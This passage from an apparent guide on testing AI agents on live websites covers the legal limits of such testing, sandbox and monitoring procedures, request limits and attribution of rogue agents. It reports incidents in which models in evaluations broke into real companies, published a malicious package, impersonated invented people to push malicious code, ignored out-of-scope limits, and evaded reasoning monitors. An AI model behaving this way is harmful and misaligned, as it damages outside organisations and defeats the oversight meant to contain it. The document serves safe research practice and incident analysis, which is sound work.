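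The weakness is harder to see when an agent posts thousands of messages on a wiki that anyone can edit, or submits incomplete visa applications through a public form. The wiki and the form worked as intended, and the fault was in the model, its instructions, or the lack of anyone watching it. A researcher could argue that a developer's failure to restrain its agents is a weakness in "internal controls", but those controls are on the developer's computers, and an experiment on the wiki accesses someone else's.

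The 2022 policy protects access "solely" for work on a security flaw, and the findings must mainly serve the security or safety of the kind of service the researcher accessed, or of its users. A study of whether a wiki can keep agents out would probably qualify, but one that uses the wiki as a place to observe an agent misbehaving might not, even if the results would be useful to wikis later. No court appears to have decided the point, so this is an interpretation. The cautious course is to rely on the policy only for tests of a site's defences and to get the operator's written permission for anything else.

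*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI safety research lacks the protection that security research has. It focuses mainly on developers, who can ban researchers from their models for demonstrating a safety problem. This also affects people who run agents, because prompting a model to misbehave may break the developer's terms even if the website has given full permission.

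In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs disclosure and bug bounty programmes for other organisations, tried to fill the gap with a safe harbour for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations can adopt it to authorise tests of their AI systems and give researchers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research. The new safe harbour extends to AI safety and to unintended behaviour that can affect security, which is much closer to what researchers who study agents do.

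A safe harbour policy works only where an organisation has adopted it. If a developer adopts one, a researcher can study its model with less fear of a lawsuit or a ban, but still needs separate permission from any live site on which the model will run.

Company policies vary. IBM (2025) promises to support good-faith research but defines it in nearly the same words as the Justice Department, including the reference to a security flaw or vulnerability, so its policy has the same gap. OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems and leaves the detailed rules to its bug bounty programme. When it launched that programme in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models said, explaining that these are not individual bugs it can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a separate form. This is a reasonable way to run a bounty, but it means that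 an invitation to report bugs may not cover experiments on a model's behaviour.

When it is unclear whether a test is allowed, the simplest remedy is to ask the organisation. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page advises researchers to do this before any borderline conduct. A short email describing the planned test, and a reply accepting it, would give a researcher more certainty than a close reading of the definitions.

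### Commercial sites and the Amazon case

On a commercial site, permission to test usually comes from a disclosure policy or a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays for reports of flaws. These programmes list the systems and kinds of finding they cover. The permission doesn't extend to anything else, even if it would be useful to the company.

Rules for automated testers are also starting to appear. After HackerOne updated its conduct rules to deal with AI tools, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) collected the records of the 590 programmes visible to a logged-in researcher. The audit comes from a project that builds such tools and so has an interest in the matter, but it sensibly advises that an autonomous tester now has to comply with a written conduct policy as well as find bugs, and avoid spoiling the programme for the next researcher.

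If a site has no testing programme, its terms of service are the only policy to go by. They can be a binding contract, but in the US this generally requires that the visitor had notice of them and showed some sign of agreement. Someone who created an account and ticked a box is therefore more likely to be bound than someone who only opened a public page. If the terms forbid automated access, running an agent through that account is a breach even if it isn't a crime.

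*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case on agents that use a site against its operator's wishes. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant had entered customers' password-protected accounts at their request without identifying itself as an AI agent. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also said the companies had agreed to pause agent shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity had later restarted it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

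Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have given that party their passwords, and that Power Ventures' access was unauthorised once it continued after Facebook's letter demanding that it stop. In March 2026 a district judge applied similar reasoning and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

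On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. No appeals court had faced the question before, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's website, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals, and relied on the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

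EFF, a digital-rights group that had argued this point in a brief to the court, called the ruling legally and technically correct. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also welcomed the ruling but stressed that it is narrow. The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, on the facts before it. It said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and it did not overrule *Power Ventures*.

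The ruling helps the company that supplies the tool, but it should not reassure researchers much. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a researcher who runs an agent has to answer for what it does. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy wrote, thinks courts may also start looking closely at what a supplier does to help, and that at some undefined point the supplier could become the responsible party. That possibility matters to researchers who host agents for other people, and to developers that run agents on their own machines with no outside user, as OpenAI did in several of the 2026 cases. The court did not consider the situation of those developers, and its reasoning doesn't obviously protect them.

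Amazon's case against Perplexity is ongoing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court left its August ruling in place. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted.

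At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This would fit the appeals court's reasoning, since an employee who tries out the assistant on Amazon is also a user, as is a researcher. In the latest ruling, on 1 December, the judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity is liable.

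A researcher should stop if an operator sends them a letter telling them to. *Power Ventures* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit, and anyone who continues after such a letter will find it very hard to claim ignorance or good faith.

### Other countries

A researcher may have to satisfy several countries' laws at once. When the agents reached the US Education Department through Arquivo.pt, they used a computer in Portugal to send requests to one in the United States, and whoever ran them may have been in a third country. Repeating this would involve at least Portuguese and US law, plus the law of the researcher's own country.

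Some governments are reforming their laws, so the table gives a date for each entry, and anyone planning a test should check for later changes.

| Jurisdiction | What the basic offence covers | Protection for good-faith research | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Seeking access to programs or data while knowing that one lacks permission (Computer Misuse Act 1990) | No statutory defence; the security minister said the government was looking at creating one | December 2025 |
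| European Union | A 2013 directive makes member states punish intentional access that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor | A 2022 directive encourages states to protect researchers but leaves the details to them | 2022 |
| Belgium | Knowingly entering a system without permission, even if nothing blocks the way | Legal protection for researchers who mean no harm, do only what is necessary, report within set deadlines and get the national cyber centre's consent before publishing | October 2024 |
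| Portugal | Access without the owner's permission or another legal basis | Exemption for finding and promptly reporting flaws, without disruption, deception or improper gain | December 2025 decree |
| Germany | Getting past special protection to reach data meant for others | No specific exemption; a 2024 draft lapsed, and the 2025 coalition agreement promised legal certainty | 2025 |
| Australia | Knowingly gaining unauthorised access to data behind an access control (federal law) | No specific exemption; researchers depend on the operator's permission | 2025 |
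| Canada | Using a computer system fraudulently and without an honest claim of right | No specific exemption, though an honest belief in one's right to access can matter | 2025 |

Belgium and Portugal have gone furthest, because their protection is written into law and doesn't depend on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges. The conditions are strict. In Belgium, researchers must send a first notice to the operator and the national cyber centre within 24 hours of discovering a possible flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. Like US policy, both countries' laws protect the search for vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether they cover research into an agent's conduct.

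In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password he had found in its software. He had reported that customers' data was exposed. A higher court upheld the conviction later that year. Many security researchers thought the conviction was unjust, but the offence has no exception for people who report what they find.

The countries differ less over terms of service. The preamble to the EU's 2013 directive states that breaking a site's terms should not by itself lead to criminal liability, much as the US charging policy does. In both places, the operator may still have a claim for breach of contract.

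### One request, two countries

Suppose a researcher finds an old request in a public web archive. An AI agent had sent the request to try to get past the search filter on a database of school records. She wants to send the same request once, from her own computer, to see whether the filter blocks it.

In the first version, a US federal agency runs the database. She didn't need permission to read the archive, but she does need it to send her request, because the request is aimed at data behind a filter. The agency's disclosure policy lists the website and allows tests for flaws, with the same limits as CISA's template. Her request tests whether the filter has a flaw, so the policy authorises it. She must stop as soon as she knows whether the filter works, leave any records alone and report what she found.

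Small changes to the plan would put it outside that permission. If an outside company hosts the database and the policy excludes its systems, she needs that company's agreement. If she sends the request through the web archive, she also needs the archive's agreement. If she tells an agent to get the records by any route, she is no longer just testing a filter, and can't promise to send only one request. Even with the original plan, a state prosecutor or the hosting company could in theory bring a case against her. The agency's authorisation would be a strong defence, but it might not succeed.

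In the second version, an English county council runs the database and has no disclosure policy. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access they know is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails. She knows what the request is for, and the council hasn't agreed to it. Her good intentions might persuade prosecutors that a case was not in the public interest, but they are not a defence under the Act.

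She shouldn't send it. She can email the archived request to the council and suggest that its staff try it on a copy of the database. If the council would rather she ran the test herself, it can reply in writing with the permission she lacks, provided the reply comes from someone entitled to give that permission and states what she may do.

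## Running or testing agents on live sites without harming the service

Even when an operator has agreed to a test, the agents can overload the site or do unexpected things on it. Running them on a private copy of the site, or on a server the researcher owns, avoids most of these problems, so it is worth checking first whether that would answer the research question.

### What a copy can and can't show

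Studies are often about the agent more than the site, so a researcher can use a mock site instead of a live one. To find out whether a model tries to get around a refusal, for example, she can build a small statistics site with invented figures, make it refuse certain requests, and see what the agent does next. She can repeat the refusal a hundred times, which a real agency would not tolerate. If the study involves a relay service, she can run her own.

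A copy of a site leaves out the real site's defences, its other visitors and the staff who would have to deal with the agents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also argues that some tests of hacking ability are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use the internet.

An agent may also behave differently if it takes the site for a simulation. Anthropic (2026) recreated a test in which its Mythos 5 model had attacked real systems. There, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

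This is a weak argument for testing on a live site, though. If a copy can't show whether an agent would attack a real site, finding out means letting the agent try to attack one. A live test makes most sense when the question is about the site, such as whether its rate limit works, and the operator also wants the answer.

### Copies with an open internet connection

A copy protects other people only if the agents can't get out of it. In 2026, models from four developers attacked real organisations from test environments that Irregular had built. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real domain. Irregular's staff usually check for this, but the domain was obscure and they missed it. The environment also had unintended internet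 access. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models attacked the real site.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into real systems. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked a company with a matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January.

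The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but nobody had properly checked this. Nobody monitored the logs in real time either. Irregular points out that the instructions for the scenario with the matching name gave the target's internal addresses. However, the prompts didn't limit the models to looking there or anywhere else.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to think they were in a simulation. It has since concluded that the models were too quick to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Either way, the most important missing safeguard was a closed network connection, and someone should have checked from inside the agent's machine before each run that it was closed.

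OpenAI (2026) discloses a similar break-in by one of its models in Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. That test also lacked network isolation. Meta had not released a full incident report, so it is hard to tell what other safeguards were missing.

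In Google's case, the test had neither network isolation nor an effective check on the name. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company's system in May, and used login details from a public repository to get into two others. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular told Google only in late July, which suggests that nobody had been watching the runs closely.

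Irregular now recommends rechecking fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new domains. Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Researchers can also use a web address ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing and nobody can register. The drawback is that a model may recognise the ending.

### Setting up a live test

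The best-known norms for sending uninvited traffic to other people's computers come from internet scanning. In 2013 Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman released ZMap, a tool that could scan almost every public internet address in under 45 minutes, along with a list of good practices. They advised researchers to coordinate with their own network administrators, explain the purpose of a scan at the addresses it comes from, honour opt-outs promptly and scan no more than the research requires.

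All of this applies to agents too. The ZMap paper also suggests spreading traffic over time or over several source addresses, but this advice needs more care with agents. A scan sends very little to each computer, while an agent can send thousands of requests to one site. Spreading those requests over time helps the site, but sending them from several addresses makes them harder for the operator to recognise and block.

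The incidents of 2026 have led testers to tighten their own rules. OpenAI, for instance, said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. For an independent researcher, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Agree on a written scope with the operator. It should state which pages and functions the agents will use, what they may do there, the dates and hours, the request limits, and whom to phone on each side to stop the test.
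2. Block every address that isn't on an approved list. Do this on a machine the agents can't control, and test the block before each run. Keep the list narrow. In a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ComplexDiscovery reports, the list left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable for software maintenance, and the model fetched the test's answers from there.
3. Use test accounts that the operator has approved, with no real people's data or staff privileges. Create new ones for each run, so that one agent can't pick up what another left behind.
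4. Identify the traffic. Programs send sites a line of text called a user agent, which says what software is making the request. It should name the project and give a contact address. Add it outside the agent's control, because a browser run by an agent will normally identify itself as an ordinary browser.
5. Cap the number of requests for all the agents together.
6. Give no write access by default. This means blocking posts, forms, uploads, emails and new accounts unless the study needs them. Reading isn't always harmless either, since a request for a page can also carry an attack.
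7. Have a person watch the outgoing requests for as long as the agents are running. Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a researcher working alone should set a much shorter time limit.
8. Fix the stop rules in advance and test the mechanism that enforces them.
9. Clean up after every run. Save the logs, then work through a list of the accounts, files and messages the agents created, and remove them with the operator's help.

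### Working out a request limit

The US Department of Education received 200,000 requests in one day, an average of 2.3 a second. DseWiki received 380,901 requests from page-fetching tools in June 2026, an average of one every seven seconds. A large site could probably handle either rate.

But an average depends on the period it covers. If all the wiki's requests came by 22 June, when the agents' posting ended, the average was one every five seconds. If the department's requests had all come within an hour, the average would have been 56 a second. Trajectory Labs' agents sent 36,411 requests to Epoch's decoy in three hours, an average of 3.4 a second, which is higher than the department's average.

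The effect on a site also depends on how long each request takes. Suppose a small site can process four requests at once. It can serve 20 ordinary pages a second if each takes 0.2 seconds, but only one search a second if each search takes four seconds, so 2.3 searches a second would overwhelm it.

Now suppose 40 agents each send that site one search at the same moment and nothing else for the rest of the hour. The site needs 40 seconds to get through the searches, and a visitor who arrives just after them has to wait about that long for any page, even though the hourly average is only one request every 90 seconds.

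So a limit has to cover bursts as well as totals. It also has to apply to all the agents together, because 40 agents that each send one request every ten seconds send four a second combined. For a small site, a sensible starting point is to send one request at a time and then pause for ten times as long as the site took to answer, an old rule of thumb for web crawlers. If searches take four seconds, this allows one request every 44 seconds, or just under 2,000 a day, and uses about 2% of the example site's capacity. The pause also gets longer if the site slows down.

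With pages that take 0.2 seconds, however, the same rule would allow about 39,000 requests a day. That could be many times the normal traffic of a volunteer-run site, and the volunteer may be paying for it. A live test therefore also needs a daily maximum, preferably one the operator sets after looking at the site's usual traffic. If the operator doesn't know what's usual, a few hundred requests would be a cautious limit for the first day.

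Messages use people's time as well as server capacity. The 487 messages to Epoch's staff in those three hours averaged one every 22 seconds. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about eight hours.

### Stop rules

A stop rule should be clear enough that nobody has to debate it while the agents are running. In most live tests, the researcher should stop if:

- the operator asks, for whatever reason;
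- an agent tries to reach an address outside the scope, even if the block holds;
- the site returns server errors, asks for fewer requests or takes twice as long as usual to respond;
- an agent comes across personal data or gets further than its test account should allow;
- an agent creates an account or tries to contact someone without approval;
- an agent's written reasoning suggests that it may be affecting people or systems outside the test;
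- the logs stop arriving or nobody is available to watch.

Software should enforce as many of these as possible by cutting the agents' network connection, because it isn't safe to rely on the agents to stop themselves. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

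The person watching should also pay more attention to what an agent does than to how it explains itself. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A list of outgoing requests would have shown the model uploading a package to a real public library.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. Telling an agent that it may report failure takes almost no effort and removes one reason for it to look for another way in.

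### The AI Security Institute's runs

The most detailed public account of a test that lacked several of these safeguards comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks, for a total of 122 runs. The agents' task was to break into the simulated systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task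 only by going out of scope.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Many were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of the task and proposed a malicious change to the code. It then invented people to vouch for the change and wrote to the maintainers under false names. A maintainer refused the change. According to the technical report that Willison excerpts, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that people's vigilance prevented it in several cases.

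AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up monitoring for the runs themselves, so some of the activity had gone unnoticed for days.

Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident. Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, and it told OpenAI on 3 August. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

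The missing safeguards were a list of approved addresses, limits on writing to real sites, and live monitoring. AISI says it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. If the agents mainly needed the internet to download tools, a local store of those tools might have been enough. But it would need careful isolation, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face first exploited a flaw in a similar system for supplying software.

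Better instructions alone might not have prevented the attack. In follow-up work that AISI and Anthropic published in October, Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

### The chance of a bad run

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8.2%. If each run independently had that chance, the chance of at least one such run in 20 would be 1 − (1 − 0.082)²⁰, or about 82%, and in 50 runs it would be about 99%. A researcher should therefore expect at least one such run even in a small study.

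The rate varied greatly between models, however. AISI's figures imply the following:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance of at least one in 20 runs | Chance of at least one in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 44% | 77% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Can't be estimated reliably | Can't be estimated reliably |
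| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 82% | 99% |

Seeing no such runs in 44 is not very reassuring. If the true rate for those five models were 6.6%, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of that result.

The runs weren't independent either. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused a login token left by another developer's agent. When bad runs cluster like this, the chance of having none is higher than the simple formula gives, but a study that has one is more likely to have several.

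Test conditions matter too. AISI's agents had instructions to attack, open internet access and no filters against hacking, which is very different from asking an ordinary product to look up school statistics. Anthropic originally counted six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That count covers only unauthorised access to real organisations, while AISI counted a wider range of actions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to show that an 8% rate from one set-up is little help in predicting the rate in another.

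Anthropic's October analysis doesn't give a general rate either. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Those percentages apply only to runs that have reached that point.

Before a live test, a researcher can better estimate the risk of something going wrong by running the same model, with the same tools and instructions, on a sealed copy of the site. Even if nothing goes wrong there, it is prudent to plan for at least one live run to go wrong.

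### AI Village's unsolicited emails

Agents can also bother people without being told to attack anything. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals while anyone can watch. Around 25 December 2025, their goal was to perform random acts of kindness. In response, they sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers, according to AI Village's own summary in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*.

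One thank-you note went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious. Willison reconstructed how the agent had found Pike's email address in a public record of a code change. Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. The agents then started building a prototype of an opt-in platform. Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, acknowledged that Pike had a strong negative experience but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

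The agents should have needed a person's approval before sending messages to strangers. The public could watch the agents but couldn't stop an email from going out. A request cap designed to protect a server wouldn't have helped much either, because a few hundred emails are a trivial load for a mail system. Clean-up also does little once somebody has read an unwanted message. If a study needs agents to correspond with people, the researcher can recruit volunteers and restrict the agents to those addresses.

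## Recording the evidence and working out whose agent it was

A site operator can erase the traces of someone else's agents by deleting a page, so a researcher should save the evidence before trying to explain it. It is harder to work out whose agents they were, because most clues that seem to point to a company could also have come from someone else.

### Saving the evidence

One person can follow this procedure without special equipment:

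1. Copy each record as soon as it turns up. Note its address, the time of the event and the time of copying, all in UTC.
2. Calculate a hash of every file, and send the list of hashes to someone outside the project.
3. Leave the original files alone and clean a second copy. Keep a list of every change.
4. Don't send a recorded request again, even to check whether it works.
5. Don't log in to exposed accounts, and don't use passwords or keys that turn up in the data.
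6. Log every inference, with the record it rests on and the best competing explanation.

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches. A hash can't show that the record was genuine to begin with, so it helps if somebody else also holds a copy. Cable and colleagues link to Arquivo.pt's own dated copies of the requests they describe, so readers can check the requests without trusting the researchers.

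Researchers can easily resend a request by accident. Opening an archive's stored copy is harmless, but asking the archive for a fresh copy sends the request to the real site. A chat program that fetches links to make previews can do the same. On DseWiki, even following a link could change a page, because the wiki's software accepted edits sent as ordinary page requests (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

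A researcher who follows this rule may never learn whether an attack would have worked. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) accepted that limit in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, their work for the security company Asymmetric Security. They examined the archived attack on the US Department of Education and reported that they had verified only an attempt.

*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from October in which agents on Tencent's cloud platform made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agents tried Amap keys they had found on the web, including one company's key and security code. A researcher who finds such a key should not test whether it still works, because that would be doing what the agents did. She should tell its owner and remove it from any data she publishes.

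The agents also sent results to temporary inboxes on a public service, and the researchers examined 16 that were readable. An inbox without a password is closer to a public page than to an email account, but it may still contain data taken from someone else. Recording when and from where somebody created the inbox, without reading its contents, is less intrusive.

### Network addresses

Researchers need to identify the agent's deployer and its model separately, and network addresses mainly help with the deployer. Public registries list who holds each block of internet addresses, so researchers can use a site's logs to find which company's network a request came from. The version of collusion.wiki's report online on 22 September traced 98.5% of about 17,000 apparent agent edits on DseWiki to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses to train and run models.

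Azure has many other customers, so this figure is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also found that, within minutes of edits from Azure, the same pages usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The agents therefore probably used OpenAI's models, but an outside customer could have been running them.

The researchers thought it unlikely that someone outside OpenAI was running the agents. The activity ran for six weeks under thousands of agent names, which would have been expensive for an outsider. The agents' tasks didn't appear in any public test that the researchers could find. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would also probably have blocked at least one of the attacks the agents tried. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

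About 250 of the edits came from outside Azure. The 4 September version of collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* lists an anonymity network and two other cloud providers among the routes the agents used. Relay services also hide an agent's address, so the Education Department's logs would presumably show requests from a Portuguese archive.

Matching individual addresses is more informative. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, studied more than 16,500 scans of UNCTADstat, a UN trade statistics site. On 6 June, 40 minutes after one of the scans, someone posted on another wiki the exact addresses that scan had used. That post and related wiki activity came from 54 Azure addresses, 45 of which had also been used to edit DseWiki while the OpenAI agents were active there.

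Rowan H-J concludes that OpenAI's agents were "highly likely" to have made the scans. The evidence is good, but the scans were public, so someone else could have copied the addresses onto the wiki, although 40 minutes would have left little time to do it. Cloud providers also reassign addresses between customers, so an overlap means less if the two sets of activity are months apart. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, which does not confirm that its agents made the scans.

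### Names and tags

Many of the agents on DseWiki gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which correctly identified their maker. But models often get their maker wrong, which *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls identity confusion. In tests for *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most of the false claims models made about their developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An agent's claim to come from a famous company is therefore weaker evidence of its origin than a claim to come from an obscure one.

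Some of the agents trying to get Amap's data said they were Claude, Anthropic's model. Eicher and colleagues think this is probably wrong. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) reports that they asked 12 models to write programs under similar restrictions and compared those programs with 426 from the agents. The Claude models wrote one standard opening line in capitals in 79–97% of their programs, but none of the agents' programs capitalized it. About two-thirds of the agents' programs fitted on one line, compared with 3–10% of Claude's. However, instructions can change a model's coding style, and the researchers don't claim to have identified the model.

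They also asked models who they were. With no system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), Tencent's Hy3 said it was Claude in 29 of 36 tests. It never said so in 12 tests in Chinese. So a model's error rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict its error rate in another.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* gives two explanations for the agents' answers. Tencent may have used instructions from Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code". Or, less likely, it was testing models trained on text written by Claude.

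A tag is a label that an agent adds to a request or a file. An agent's tag and the name it gives for itself often have the same cause, so an investigator who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident. Eicher and colleagues found that Claude puts its name in tags once it has said its name in a conversation. A model that is wrong about its maker could therefore give a wrong name and a matching wrong tag.

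Suppose a researcher initially thinks OpenAI and somebody else are equally likely to have run the agents. Suppose also that OpenAI's agents always use its name and that 12% of other agents do, which is roughly the share of models in *Just Ask* that falsely claimed to be OpenAI's. Seeing the name raises the probability that OpenAI was responsible to 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89%. If she then treats a matching tag as independent evidence, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.12²), or about 99%, although she may have learned nothing new from it.

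### Timing

Timing can tie a request to the system that sent it. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* describes an example from a preliminary report on the Amap agents. One request reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address became public. Only the environment that created the inbox could have known the address at that point, so the request could not have come from a curious onlooker.

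A site's own timestamps are much more reliable than dates that agents write themselves, provided the researcher knows which time zone the site uses. One agent on DseWiki called itself "OpenAIJul3Watcher", but each agent had apparently been given a random date.

Evidence also becomes less reliable once agents can read about the investigation. Eicher and colleagues published their preliminary report on 4 October, while the Amap agents were still running. NDTV reports that one agent then used the word "fleet", which the researchers had coined. The researchers added text to their web page that only agents would notice, inviting agents to ask for help fetching data, and questioned those that replied.

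On 7 October an agent wrote that it was running in a Tencent "hysandbox". The preliminary report had already published that name, which the researchers had found in the agents' web traffic, so the agent may have been repeating what it had read rather than independently confirming the finding. Answers like this should go in a separate file from evidence collected before publication.

Tencent acknowledged the agents on 16 October. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, the company said it had been using them to evaluate third-party models, and that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible. The preliminary report had pointed to Tencent's own models, so if the company's account is correct, the researchers identified the deployer but misidentified the model.

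### A benchmark match identifies the task

Anyone can test an agent on the questions in a public benchmark. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents 900 web-search tasks in 17 fields and has a public leaderboard. Google helped create the benchmark, but an agent working on one of its questions could also belong to OpenAI, a start-up comparing models or a student with a cloud account.

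Transluce treats another case the same way. On 4 October, its volunteer blog described agents that used public web services to answer a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The question came from Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, but the entry lists the model and operator as unknown.

A private set of questions would narrow down whose agent it was much more, since few people could be using it. But an outsider can rarely prove that the questions are private, and failing to find them online is only weak evidence that they are.

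### Transluce's reports of September 2026

The report of 23 September uses public records from urlquery.net, a link-scanning service. Cable and colleagues mark some of its evidence as higher confidence and some as moderate. They are less sure that the earliest activity, from November 2025, came from the same agents, because that activity used simpler methods.

The researchers link the hacking attempts on Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to OpenAI's agents on DseWiki because the targets, tactics and timing match. They don't make that link for the University of New Mexico. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* says the agents there were trying to get a photograph and sent seven probes, which gives an investigator little to compare.

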